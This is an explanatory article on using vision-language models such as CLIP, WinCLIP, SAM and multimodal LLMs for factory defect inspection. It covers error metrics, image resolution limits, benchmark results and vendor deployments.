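# Vision-language models in factory inspection and engineering design: reliability and safety

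## The models and their uses in factories

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to decide whether a manufactured part is fit to ship. Factories have relied on it for decades, mostly with software that engineers write or train for one product at a time. A vision-language model is a large model that handles images and text together, and an engineer can steer it with a sentence or an example picture where older systems need a training run. It is a type of foundation model, a large model that a developer pretrains on broad data and that others reuse for many tasks with little or no retraining. Manufacturers and their suppliers are trying such models for finding and outlining defects, writing inspection reports, reading engineering drawings and generating computer-aided designs.

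Inspection with vision-language models appeals most to factories whose products change often. It is harder to establish how widely factories use it, because the term "AI inspection" also covers many systems that contain no language model, and most public figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology.

### From the camera to the reject gate

When a part arrives at an inspection station on a conveyor or in a fixture, a sensor triggers a lamp flash and the camera takes a picture. Software on a nearby controller converts the picture into a score or label, and a rule converts that into a verdict of pass or flag. The controller then signals the reject mechanism, which may be an air jet, a pusher, a diverter gate or sometimes a robot. The mechanism is usually downstream of the camera, so the controller has to track each part and have its verdict before the part reaches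 the mechanism. If the belt moves at half a metre a second and the gate is one metre past the camera, the station has two seconds to take the picture, reach a verdict and operate the gate.

Much of the computing stays at the station, partly for speed. In Vision Systems Design's *Cognex’s Brian Benoit Answers Our Questions about the In-Sight 6900 Vision Controller* (2026), Benoit, a product director at the machine-vision company Cognex, describes a controller that handles triggering, capture, inference and decision locally to avoid network delay. He also calls image formation a critical first step. A model cannot find a crack that the image does not show. In *AI下车间，守住出厂最后一关*, 应 and 徐 (2026) report from Shenglong, a car-parts manufacturer in Ningbo, where Ge Qijie, the head of its digitalisation and logistics centre, told them that the same crack can disappear completely when the lighting,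 angle or working conditions change.

A part flagged as defective can sometimes be repaired instead of scrapped. At Audi's Neckarsulm plant, a system finds weld splatter on the underbody of a car and marks it with light, and a robot arm then grinds it off, according to a company release published by Sports247, *Audi scales up deployment of artificial intelligence in production*.

### One detector for every product

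The usual tool for the software step is the conventional anomaly detector, a vision-only model that engineers fit to defect-free images of one product and that flags deviations from them. Its main advantage is that it needs no images of defects, which are scarce on a well-run production line. A factory that has labelled images of defects can train a classifier on them instead. With either method, engineers have to fit or train a new model for each product.

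SERES, a Chinese maker of electric vehicles, used to have outside suppliers build an inspection model for each new vehicle or component variant, according to IBM's *Scaling AI-powered quality inspections across manufacturing operations*. Electronics plants change products even faster. The Siemens factory in Erlangen makes more than a thousand products a year. Evertiq's *Siemens partners with Nvidia to advance AI-powered PCB inspection* (2026) explains that a new circuit board normally requires a physical prototype before its optical inspection can be trained. That wait often lasted weeks, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達攜西門子打造全AI驅動工廠 德國搶攻智慧製造*. Bosch inspected fuel-injection components by hand for years at its Feuerbach plant because the products were too complex and the lines too different from one another for either rule-based or AI-assisted optical inspection.

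A vision-language model could inspect a new product without being retrained. Engineers call this zero-shot use, meaning that the model has had no training examples of that product. *Analyzing VLM-Based Approaches for Anomaly Classification and Segmentation* (2026) gives an example in which an engineer types "missing capacitor" and the model looks for that defect on a board design that is new to it. The paper presents this as motivation, not as a measured result. In a less strict version, the engineer can add a reference image of a defect-free part for the model to compare with.

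Another solution is to make per-product detectors cheaper. SERES engineers now label images and train models themselves on IBM's platform. They have deployed more than 115 models, and IBM and SERES put the saving in development and deployment costs at 60%. Cognex advertises classifiers that need only 10 to 20 training images. Siemens generates simulated pictures of good and faulty boards, so that training can start before the first real board exists. All of these approaches still require training on the specific product. A vision-language model therefore now has to outperform a detector that a plant engineer can set up from a couple of dozen pictures, rather than one that a supplier builds to order.

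The minimum number of images needed is open to dispute. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *AI Quality Vision* warns that a few reference images are not enough, and that AI vision needs large, constantly refreshed image sets covering the full range of variants and failure modes. Shenglong's experience is consistent with this, as its staff have labelled tens of thousands of defect images and are still collecting samples taken under extreme conditions.

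### Three kinds of vision-language tool

A contrastive model scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. An engineer writes one phrase for a good part and another for a damaged one, and the model classifies the part by which phrase fits the picture better. WinCLIP, by Jeong and colleagues, adapts CLIP to detect defects with few or no example images. The output is a number without an explanation, and the station can compare it with a threshold, as it does with the number from a conventional anomaly detector.

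A promptable segmentation model outlines a region that someone indicates with a point, a box or, in later versions, a phrase. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) is the standard example. The outline is useful for measuring a defect, such as a scratch when the specification allows scratches up to a certain length. SAM will outline a drilled hole as readily as a crack, so another model or a person has to decide what to outline and whether it matters.

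A multimodal language model takes images as input and answers in text. Examples include the general-purpose assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the open model LLaVA. Such a model can name the type of defect, describe where it is and draft the report, which neither CLIP nor SAM can do. AnomalyGPT, an early research system, joined an image encoder to a language model to detect industrial defects and explain them in words. *SemiFA* (2026) applies the idea to failure analysis of chips. It uses LLaVA for the report but bases defect classification on DINOv2, a vision-only encoder.

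A conventional anomaly detector is narrower than a vision-language model, but it has detailed information about one product. It cannot name the defects it finds, and it flags harmless changes of colour as well as real faults because both deviate from its training pictures. With a vision-language model in zero-shot use, the engineer can specify in words which deviations matter, but what the model counts as "scratched" depends on broad training data rather than the tolerance on the drawing. These differences explain much about where each kind of model fails.

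### Counting the errors

A station can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a defective part that the system passes. A false reject is a good part that the system flags. To turn these into rates, count four groups of parts: defective and flagged (TP, for true positives), defective and passed (FN, the misses), good and flagged (FP, the false rejects), and good and passed (TN). Then:

- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share of defective parts passed
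- false-reject rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of good parts flagged
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of defective parts flagged, which equals 1 − miss rate
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged parts that are defective
- F2-score = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Suppose a production line makes 10,000 parts a day, 50 of them defective, and its inspection system has a recall of 95% and a false-reject rate of 2%. On an average day, the parts would divide as follows:

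| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Good | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 246.5 | 9,753.5 | 10,000 |

On average, the system misses 2.5 defective parts a day and rejects 199 good ones. Of the 246.5 parts it rejects, 47.5 are defective, a precision of about 19%, so the reject bin holds roughly four good parts for every bad one.

The cause is the mix. Good parts outnumber defective ones by about 200 to one on this line, and 2% of a very large number is more than 95% of a small one. If p is the share of parts that are defective, then

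precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-reject rate)

The same system, run on a test set of 500 defective and 500 good parts, flags 475 of the defective parts and 10 of the good ones. Its precision is now 98%, only because p has risen from 0.5% to 50%. Research test sets tend to be rich in defects because they are meant to test defect detection, so a precision figure from such a set does not carry over to a production line. The line in the example would need a false-reject rate of about 0.48% for even half of its rejected parts to be defective at the same recall.

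Recall and the false-reject rate do not change with the share of defective parts in this way, so they are the two figures to ask a supplier for. They do depend on which defects and good parts were used in the test.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor substitute. The system in the example scores 98.0%, while a system that passes every part without inspecting it would score 99.5%. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reports 99.7% accuracy at a Volkswagen welding site, against 80% for human inspectors. The system may well be excellent, but readers can't work out from this figure how many bad welds got through without also knowing how many there were.

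The F2-score combines precision and recall into one number and gives recall more weight. It equals 5 TP / (5 TP + 4 FN + FP), so one miss counts as much as four false rejects. The right ratio depends on the part, and four is surely too low for a brake component. Because the score includes precision, it also depends on the proportion of defective parts. The example system scores 0.96 on the balanced test set and 0.53 on the production line.

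For outlines there is a separate measure. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap of the predicted and the true region divided by their combined area:

IoU = area(predicted ∩ true) / area(predicted ∪ true)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the model's outline and the true outline overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and small errors in position lower it sharply for thin defects. Suppose a scratch is 2 pixels wide and 100 long, and the model outlines it with the right shape but one pixel to the side. The overlap is 100 pixels, the combined area is 300, and the IoU is 0.33, although an inspector would count the scratch as found. A low IoU on scratches and cracks can therefore mean that the model detected them badly or that it placed the outlines slightly wrong, and someone has to look at the images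 to tell which.

### What factories use now

According to vendors' own statements up to November 2026, the inspection products on general sale are trained vision models. Vision-language models are used alongside them to recheck parts that another machine has flagged or to monitor assembly work.

Cognex (2026) announced on 13 May 2026 that OneVision, its platform for building inspection models, was generally available. The beta began in June 2025 and, by Cognex's count, had more than 100 customers. Engineers label images and train models in the cloud, then send the finished models to cameras and controllers in the plant. The inspection itself runs on hardware at the line and needs no cloud connection. Cognex names no vision-language model in the announcement. The controller that Benoit describes, which works with OneVision, uses classifiers based on the transformer, a network design also used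 in language models. These classifiers learn from a customer's sample images, and users don't direct them with text.

In Cognex's release, Essity, a hygiene-products company, says that a reliable inspection of package seals once took more than a year to develop, and that with OneVision it could "build and demonstrate a viable solution in less than a day". Cognex's heading shortens this to "from one year to one day", but demonstrating a solution does not show that it is reliable. Schneider Electric reports doubled yield and dramatically fewer false rejects. The release gives no miss rates or false-reject rates.

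On 4 November 2026 NVIDIA (2026) described its Factory Operations Blueprint, a reference design for software agents that investigate production problems. Developers can request early access. In the worked example, an automated optical inspection machine on a circuit-board line raises an alert, a visual inspection agent checks the board again, a robot carries it to rework, and another agent looks for the cause and writes a report. According to the AI-generated summary on the same page, which NVIDIA tells readers to verify, the inspection agent calls Cosmos. If so, a vision-language model is probably involved, but it would check only boards that a conventional machine has already flagged. Developers decide which steps need an operator's review.

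NVIDIA gives the name Cosmos to several models. Cosmos Reason is a vision-language model that, NVIDIA says, can read maps of defects across a silicon wafer and compare them with "golden" references after fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning is further training, this is not zero-shot use. At Siemens in Erlangen, Cosmos instead helps generate the synthetic images used to train the optical inspection system. According to 聯合新聞網, Siemens claims that this approach brings new boards to market up to 40% sooner and cuts engineering work by up to 85%. These are best-case figures for preparation time and don't measure how many faulty boards the trained system catches.

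In a working plant at Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, the vendor DeepHow uses the vision-language model Cosmos to monitor people doing assembly work. The system compares live video with the approved procedure and alerts staff when a step goes wrong. DeepHow claims 99% accuracy at recognising critical steps and a 3% improvement in first-pass yield, the share of units that come out right without rework. It is unclear from the release whether that improvement is three percentage points or 3% of the old figure.

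Other projects labelled generative AI do not judge images. MarkLines' *BMW Regensburg plant uses AI to improve vehicle inspections* describes a pilot called GenAI4Q at the plant, which builds about 1,400 cars a day. According to BMW Group's *Artificial intelligence as a quality booster*, the software works out which checks each car needs and in what order, and it transcribes what employees dictate as they record the findings.

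Shenglong gives the fullest account of any manufacturer, describing a model it developed itself. Customers had found twisted rubber seals in an export order, and the whole batch was about to be returned. Shenglong had its staff abroad photograph the parts one by one and send the pictures home, where it ran its model on them. It then removed the bad parts and delivered the rest. In the first half of 2026 it built AI inspection into its automatic line, and every part now goes through it. Ge told 应 and 徐 that the machine is far more accurate than people at spotting a twisted seal, but gave no figures. He also explained that pictures alone are not always enough. A seal may sit slightly short and the cavity pressure may read high, yet the part meets its specification after a later pressing step, so the company now combines images with pressure and assembly data before it decides.

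Using these models therefore takes more than typing a phrase and pointing a camera, and the trade press is also cautious. Vision Systems Design's *Vision Language Models (VLMs) Explained* presents them as an aid to human operators and says that training them takes large datasets from the site. If this is generally true, the models lose much of their advantage over a separately trained detector.

Engineers in design offices are trying the same models, mainly to read drawings and requirements and to write CAD programs (code that builds a three-dimensional part when run in computer-aided design software). In a related use at the Chinese carmaker SAIC, software agents built on Alibaba's Qwen models check the documents in which engineers list how a design could fail, and people review the results, according to 上海经信委's *DFMEA审核从“抽检”到“全检”，单份审核效率提升80%* (2026).

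## How the models turn an image into a verdict

A neural network first converts the image into lists of numbers called feature vectors, or embeddings. Each vector describes either the whole image or one small patch of it, and patches that look alike get vectors that lie close together. Engineers usually take a network that a developer has pretrained on a very large set of images and leave most or all of it unchanged. The methods differ in how they use the vectors to judge the part.

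### PatchCore, the detector to beat

Researchers often compare vision-language models with PatchCore, a conventional anomaly detector that Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) presented in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*.

To set up PatchCore, an engineer collects pictures of good parts, about 200 to 300 per product in the usual research test sets. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, processes each picture, and PatchCore takes the output of the network's middle layers. Roth and colleagues avoid the last layers, which lose detail about position and specialise in telling everyday objects apart. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives a 28 by 28 grid of 784 vectors, each describing a patch and its immediate surroundings. The network's weights never change, so fitting PatchCore to a new product only requires storing its vectors.

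There are too many vectors to search each time a new part is inspected. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports about 200,000 for a typical product. PatchCore selects a smaller set by repeatedly adding the vector farthest from all those already selected, until it has, for example, 1% of the original number. Random selection would mostly keep near-copies of the most common surface. It could lose a rare but legitimate feature, such as a stamped date code, and the detector would then flag that feature on good parts. The selected vectors form the memory bank.

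When a new part arrives, PatchCore computes its 784 vectors and finds the nearest stored vector for each. The largest of these distances is the score:

score = max over patches p of [ min over stored vectors m of distance(p, m) ]

Suppose 783 patches of a casting each lie within 1.5 units of a stored vector, and one patch, over a crack, lies 4.2 units from its nearest match. The casting's score is the largest distance, 4.2. The full method also raises the score when the nearest stored vector is itself rare. Plotting each distance at its patch's position in the image produces a heat map of where the part deviates.

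PatchCore gets a near-perfect score on MVTec AD, the best-known public test set, but it can give unusual, harmless leather grain as high an anomaly score as a cut. It compares each image patch with stored patches from anywhere on the good parts, so an undamaged component in the wrong place may still match one.

### Comparing a picture with phrases

A contrastive model replaces the memory bank with text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned pictures from the web to give a picture and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

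Given the phrases "a photo of a normal part" and "a photo of a damaged part", the model computes the picture's similarity to each, s_normal and s_damaged, and a formula called the softmax turns the two similarities into shares that add up to 1:

p(damaged) = exp(s_damaged / τ) / [ exp(s_damaged / τ) + exp(s_normal / τ) ]

The temperature constant τ sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the result. If s_normal is 0.24, s_damaged is 0.26 and τ is 0.01, then p(damaged) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

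The softmax only compares the phrases with each other, so a score of 0.88 does not mean an 88% chance of a defect. If the camera photographed an empty belt, the similarities might be 0.05 and 0.07. Neither phrase would fit the picture, but the score would still be 0.88 at the original temperature. The score also depends on the temperature. With τ at 0.05, the original picture scores 0.60.

Plain CLIP does this poorly for small defects because one vector has to describe the whole picture. *WinCLIP* (Jeong, Zou and colleagues, 2023) found that comparing the phrases with the vectors of individual patches does not solve the problem. CLIP's training matched only whole pictures with text, and its patch vectors do not line up with phrases.

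WinCLIP gets around this with sliding windows. It shrinks the picture to 240 by 240 pixels, which the encoder divides into a 15 by 15 grid of patches. A window of 2 by 2 patches (32 pixels square) moves across the picture one patch at a time, and so does a window of 3 by 3 patches (48 pixels square). If no window extends past the edge, there are 196 small windows and 169 larger ones. For each window, the encoder processes only the patches inside it, as though they were a complete picture, and WinCLIP compares the result with the phrases. Skipping the patches outside the window saves considerable computation. In the paper's test, WinCLIP took 389 milliseconds per image, compared with 1,442 for cutting the image into tiles and enlarging each one.

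Most pixels lie under several windows. WinCLIP combines their scores with a harmonic mean, which leans towards the lowest value, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18 rather than the ordinary average of 0.5. This suppresses false alarms, but it must also weaken some real ones. In zero-shot use, the windows produce only the heat map. The part's overall score comes from the full picture, averaged over several crops, so a small scratch can show up on the map of a part that passes.

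WinCLIP also replaces the two phrases with two large sets. It combines seven expressions for a good part and four for a damaged one with 22 sentence templates, which gives 154 sentences for good parts and 88 for damaged ones, and averages the vectors of each set. AnomalyCLIP, a later method, learns its prompts in training, so the engineer writes none. Anyone reusing such a method should check the code. *Analyzing VLM-Based Approaches for Anomaly Classification and Segmentation* describes WinCLIP with different window sizes and a score that takes the highest similarity to any phrase, good or damaged. That score would rate a flawless part as highly as a broken one. In the paper's rerun, WinCLIP's accuracy was far below the published figure.

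Jeong and colleagues report that WinCLIP misses tiny defects and wrongly flags harmless dots on pills and holes that belong in a circuit board. It also fails on missing or misplaced parts. One of their examples is a missing capacitor, which advocates like to use as an example of a defect an engineer could type in. Some defects can hardly be identified without a comparison, such as a metal nut that is undamaged but lying upside down. WinCLIP+ therefore adds one or a few reference images, stores their vectors and measures distances to them much as PatchCore does, then averages the result with the score from the phrases.

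### Outlining a region with SAM

SAM outlines a region of an image in two stages. A large encoder converts the image into an embedding, and a small decoder combines the embedding with a prompt, such as a point or a box, to mark the pixels in the region the prompt indicates.

On an automatic line, another model has to supply SAM's prompt. *Prompt Engineering in the Segment Anything Model* (Jiang, Li and Cheng, 2025) describes pipelines in which a detector draws boxes and passes them to SAM. CrackESS, for example, finds cracks with YOLOv8, a detector that engineers train on labelled examples. Grounding DINO takes a phrase instead, so an engineer can type "scratch" and get boxes without training the model. A rule then turns SAM's outline into a verdict. If each pixel covers 0.049 mm and the outline is 82 pixels long, the scratch is about 4 mm long, and the part passes if the limit is 5 mm.

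SAM outlines harmless features as readily as defects because its training rewarded overlap with an object's true shape, regardless of what the object was. It often draws a neat outline when given a box around a shadow or a stain, so a neat outline is not evidence of a defect.

The detector's errors also carry through the pipeline. When Grounding DINO proposes no box, SAM has nothing to outline and the part passes. A badly placed prompt also worsens the result. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark with a 29% performance gap on complex image types, where prompts placed by people did better than automatic ones.

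SAM 3, which Meta released in late 2025, puts the search and the outlining into one model. SAM 2 accepts points, boxes and rough masks. According to *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025), SAM 3 also accepts a phrase, or example images of what to include and what to leave out, and outlines every matching object in the picture. For each candidate region it multiplies two estimates:

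p(match) = p(this region fits the phrase) × p(the phrase applies somewhere in this picture)

If a dark line matches "scratch" with a score of 0.8, but the estimated probability that the picture contains any scratch is only 0.05, the combined score is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the line is rejected. This should reduce false alarms on a production line, where most pictures contain no scratch.

SAM 3 still needs a rule for how long a scratch may be, and it cannot outline an absent component. An engineer checking for missing capacitors would do better to prompt for "capacitor" and compare the count with the parts list. SAM 3 may also recognize the names of defects less reliably than everyday words. The SAM 3 paper illustrates phrase prompts with ripe apples in an orchard, and apples surely appear far more often in training data than porosity in a casting.

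### Asking a multimodal language model

When an engineer sends a picture to a multimodal language model and asks whether the part is defective, an image encoder converts the picture into vectors, roughly one per patch of the image. A small connecting network, the projector, turns these vectors into tokens, the units the model uses to process text. The model then handles the picture and the question as one sequence and generates an answer a word at a time. The inspection station's software has to extract "pass" or "flag" from that text.

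This method takes the least preparation of any because it needs only a picture and a question. Recent models can also write out the coordinates of a box around the defect. However, the station has no score to compare with a threshold unless the engineer finds another way to get a number from the model.

The models are again least reliable on small defects. *EAGLE* (Peng, Huang and Choi, 2026) attributes this to the image encoders, which developers train mainly to match the overall content of a picture with text. It also cites findings that the models can give text up to nine times as much weight as the image when generating an answer, so a misleading sentence in the prompt can outweigh a plainly visible defect.

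A reference image helps WinCLIP+, but it helps a language model less than one would expect. *AD-Copilot* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing models usually encode each image separately and only then compare the two, at the level of meaning. The model can report a hole that is in one part and not the other, because that is a difference in meaning, but a faint scratch may be lost in the encoding, before the images are compared.

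The researchers call the benefit of a reference image negligible, although their figures show a small gain. One reference image raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, from 69% to 72% on a set of multiple-choice questions about industrial parts, and eight did no better than one. The models they compared date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may make better use of reference images.

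To fix this, the developers added a component that compares the vectors of the two images directly and summarises the differences in 100 additional tokens. It worked, but training required more than 620,000 samples from 327 product categories and about 2,400 GPU hours. Few manufacturers could repeat that, but they could use the finished model, which the developers have released. The model still did worse than people at deciding whether a part is defective, though it matched or beat them at describing the defect.

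### Letting a detector point and a language model describe

That split suggests using a conventional detector to find the defect and a language model to describe it. EAGLE does this without training either model. PatchCore scores the picture, and the software compares the score with a threshold calculated from training pictures of good parts. If the score is above the threshold, the software draws red boxes around the suspicious regions and adds the sentence "This image is predicted as abnormal." Otherwise, it draws no boxes and adds a prediction that the part is normal. The language model gets all of this along with the question.

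The danger is that the language model simply repeats PatchCore's result. In one case, a language model working alone correctly passed a piece of wood, but changed its answer when PatchCore wrongly flagged the grain. Peng and colleagues counter this by giving the image more weight when PatchCore's score falls in a doubtful range just above the threshold. With that adjustment, the model passed the wood again.

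The language model seems to add little to the verdict, so the reason to combine it with PatchCore is the description it provides. Across five language models and three test sets, the combination scored between about 6 percentage points below PatchCore alone and 2 points above it. The combination also can't find defects that both parts miss. On one set of capsules, PatchCore caught 32% of the defective ones and the language model caught 28%, and combining them brought no meaningful improvement.

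A factory could send only the flagged parts to the language model. On the earlier example line, that would be about 247 parts a day instead of 10,000. The language model could then clear some of the false rejects, at the risk of releasing a bad part. It could not catch defects the detector missed, because it would not receive those parts.

### Using SAM to train a smaller model

Another kind of hybrid uses the large model only before production starts. Tracing a defect's outline is slow and takes expertise, so *Boxes2Pixels* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) starts from boxes around the defects, which people can draw quickly. It uses SAM, the large model, to turn each box into an outline, then trains a small model on the outlines to run alone in production.

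SAM repeatedly outlines shadows and surface texture by mistake, and it misses thin or faint cracks even when the box contains them. A model trained on these outlines learns the same mistakes. Boxes2Pixels therefore switches to the small model's label during training wherever SAM has marked a pixel as background but the small model is more than 90% confident of a defect. The method never erases a defect that SAM has marked.

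Lendering and colleagues tested this on drone photographs of wind-turbine blades, with hand-drawn outlines for the test images. The correction raised the share of defect pixels found from 62% to 81%. They say that false alarms did not rise disproportionately, which their figures partly support. The recall and IoU they report imply that precision fell from about 78% to 73%. In the abstract, they report that the method beat the strongest rival by 6.97 points in defect IoU, but in their results 6.97 points is the gain from adding the correction, and the lead over the strongest rival is 6.42 points.

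The finished model takes 6.2 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor. Someone has to find real defects and draw boxes around them first, so the model is not zero-shot. Blades photographed outdoors are also quite different from machined parts under controlled light.

### How small defects disappear

All of these methods can fail before any comparison begins, because the software usually shrinks the image to fit the network. If a circuit board 200 mm wide fills an image 4,096 pixels wide, a scratch 0.1 mm wide is about 2 pixels wide. Shrinking the image to 336 pixels, the input size of the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, reduces the scratch to 0.17 pixels.

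Shrinking an image averages a line narrower than a pixel with its surroundings, so the line fades but does not disappear completely. A scratch 60 grey levels darker than the board becomes a line about 10 levels darker, which the board's own texture can easily hide. A pit 0.1 mm across shrinks in both directions and ends up less than 2 levels darker, and changing the phrase or threshold cannot recover it.

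The loss at other input sizes, for the same board, is as follows:

| Method | Input width (pixels) | Width of a 0.1 mm scratch (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, as Roth and colleagues ran it | 224 | 0.11 |
| WinCLIP, Jeong and colleagues | 240 | 0.12 |
| Boxes2Pixels, Lendering and colleagues | 518 | 0.26 |
| AD-Copilot, Jiang and colleagues | 2,800 | 1.4 |
| Original camera image | 4,096 | 2.0 |

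PatchCore does no better here than the vision-language models. AD-Copilot comes closest to the camera's resolution, but the detail takes many tokens. An image of 2,800 by 2,800 pixels becomes about 10,000 tokens, and AD-Copilot's developers capped the entire input at 20,000, so full-size images of a part and its reference would leave no room for anything else. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of tokens and multiplies the computation needed to compare them by about sixteen.

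Input limits for commercial models change between releases, and some services shrink large pictures before the model processes them. The engineer should look up the limit for the exact model and setting in use, then send a picture of a part with a known 0.1 mm scratch to check whether the scratch is still visible to the model.

The usual remedy is tiling, which means cutting the picture into full-resolution pieces and inspecting each one. Covering the 4,096-pixel image with 336-pixel tiles takes 169 tiles (13 rows of 13), or 225 if neighbouring tiles overlap by a fifth so that no defect falls on a seam. Each tile takes as much computation as the whole shrunken picture did. A station with two seconds to decide would have less than 12 milliseconds for each of the 169 tiles if it processed them one after another. WinCLIP, at its measured speed, would need just over two minutes to process 324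 of its smaller tiles. The Boxes2Pixels model would process 64 tiles in about 0.4 seconds on an expensive processor.

Tiling also raises the chance of a false reject. If the model wrongly flags one clean tile in a thousand, and the errors are independent, then 1 − 0.999¹⁶⁹, or about 16%, of good boards with 169 tiles will have at least one flagged tile. To keep false rejects at 2% of boards, the model could flag only about one clean tile in 8,400. Tiles also lack context, so a model can't tell whether a component belongs on a bare patch of board unless it has the matching tile from a good board.

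Combining tiling with a detector reduces the computation needed. A small, fast detector scans the tiles, and the language model receives only a full-resolution crop around each area the detector flags. A 336-pixel crop covers about 16 mm of the board, and the scratch is still 2 pixels wide. If the detector has found the scratch, the language model has a fair chance of describing it.

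## What benchmark results say about real parts

Most published scores for inspection models come from a handful of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images with known answers. A benchmark score predicts how a model will do on a particular part only if the benchmark's images and defects resemble that part's, so a model that is nearly perfect on public images can still be useless on a factory's own.

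### The Bosch and Karlsruhe study

The clearest example is *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?* (Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues, 2025), from the car-parts supplier Bosch and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. It tested several models on Bosch's own inspection images and on public ones.

The Bosch images show the inside of electronic packages, which consist of several bonded layers. The inspection machine holds each package under water while a sensor head moves across it, sending ultrasonic pulses and recording the echoes. Each position becomes one grey pixel. The researchers had 231 images of good packages and 32 that showed a void, a crack or a delamination (a gap where layers have separated).

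They gave four segmentation pipelines a short phrase such as "defect". Each pipeline pairs SAM with another model that links the phrase to a region. CLIP Surgery is a version of CLIP modified for this purpose, and SAA+ is a pipeline designed for finding anomalies. To check that the software worked, the researchers also had every pipeline outline cats in pet photographs. The table gives the average IoU over the images that contained a defect or a cat:

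| Pipeline | Bosch ultrasonic images | MVTec AD | Pet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO + SAM | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| SAM + CLIP | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| CLIP Surgery + SAM | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| SAA+ | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

The zeros on the ultrasonic images came from larger errors than slightly misplaced outlines. Grounding DINO with SAM outlined large areas of defect-free material, and the other pipelines missed the defects. SAA+ did best on MVTec AD, but its developers had evaluated it on that dataset and may have chosen settings that suit it.

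Baeuerle and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's multimodal language model. They aligned the images so that the product always sat in the same position, then sent Gemini each image with a defect-free reference image and asked whether any defects were visible. Gemini's F2-score was 0.99 on MVTec AD and 0.37 on the ultrasonic images.

Gemini's F2-score of 0.37 is lower than the 0.41 a system would get by flagging all 263 ultrasonic images without examining them. Such a system would catch all 32 defects but reject all 231 good packages, for a score of 160 / (160 + 231). The researchers do not report recall or precision, and very different results would give a score of 0.37. Gemini could have caught 11 of the 32 defects and rejected 10 of the 231 good packages, or caught 28 defects and rejected 222 good packages.

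When the researchers worked with process engineers to write a longer prompt describing the package's structure and the appearance of its defects, the score fell to 0.31. A longer prompt also lowered the MVTec AD score from 0.99 to 0.92. The ultrasonic prompts contain product details that Bosch keeps confidential, so outsiders can't check whether better wording would have improved the result.

The ultrasonic images do contain enough information to find many of the defects. In a preliminary study, the same team trained a classifier on four fifths of the labelled images from this set and tested it on the rest in each of five rounds. It reached an F2-score of 0.82. Over the whole set, that could mean anything from 7 misses with no false rejects to no misses with 35 false rejects, so the classifier was not ready for a production line either.

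The comparison with Gemini is not quite fair, because the classifier learned from labelled defects while Gemini had a text prompt and one good example. The study also covers only one type of product and uses an imaging method very different from ordinary photography. With only 32 defective images, a few different verdicts would change the scores noticeably. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its result is weak evidence of how they would perform. Still, an engineer who had chosen Gemini for its score of 0.99 would have had no reason to expect the 0.37.

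### What MMAD measures

A score can also mislead because of what it counts. *MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark for multimodal language models in inspection, contains 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images of 38 kinds of product, taken from four public sets. OpenAI's GPT-4V drafted the questions from images in which the researchers had marked the defects in red, and 26 people spent more than 200 hours checking the drafts. In the standard test, the model being tested also gets a reference image.

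The benchmark has seven tasks. One is to judge whether the part is defective, four cover a defect's type, position, appearance and likely effect, and two cover the product itself. The headline score is the unweighted average of the seven, so the first task, which is the one needed at an inspection station, counts for only one seventh of it.

AD-Copilot, the model with an added component for comparing two images, has one of the highest published scores. Jiang and colleagues, several of whom had also built MMAD, report 82.3% for the version that reasons before it answers. The table compares it with people and with GPT-4o, the best model in the original 2024 test. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

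| Task | Experts | Ordinary people | GPT-4o | AD-Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective or not | 95.2 | 86.9 | 68.6 | 74.0 |
| Type of defect | 75.0 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 74.3 |
| Position of defect | 92.3 | 85.6 | 55.6 | 76.4 |
| Appearance of defect | 83.3 | 71.3 | 73.2 | 84.9 |
| Effect of defect | 94.2 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 86.9 |
| Type of product | 86.1 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 91.9 |
| Details of product | 80.4 | 69.7 | 82.8 | 87.7 |
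| Average | 86.7 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 82.3 |

AD-Copilot's developers say it surpasses human experts on several tasks. It does so on three, and two of those concern the product, which production-line operators already know. AD-Copilot scores 21 points below the experts at judging whether a part is defective, a task where guessing would score 50%. If it had scored 50% on that task and the same on the others, its average would still be 78.9%, just above that of ordinary people.

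The human scores are also imprecise, because only three experts and five other people answered a sample of 177 questions, or about 25 per task if the sample was even. If each expert then got one more question right on a task, their average score would rise by four points, which is more than AD-Copilot's 1.6-point lead on describing defects. The experts were researchers in anomaly detection, and none of the scores shows how well an inspector who has handled the same casting for ten years would do.

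AD-Copilot, which is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raised that model's average accuracy by 10 points, but most of the improvement came on tasks other than judging whether a part is defective. Accuracy on that task rose by only 3 points, from 71.1% to 74.0%. In the same paper's comparison, general models did much worse on it when they reasoned before answering. Qwen3-VL fell from 68.7% to 56.3%, and Seed1.5-VL, a commercial model, fell from 65.3% to 55.9%, which is not far above guessing.

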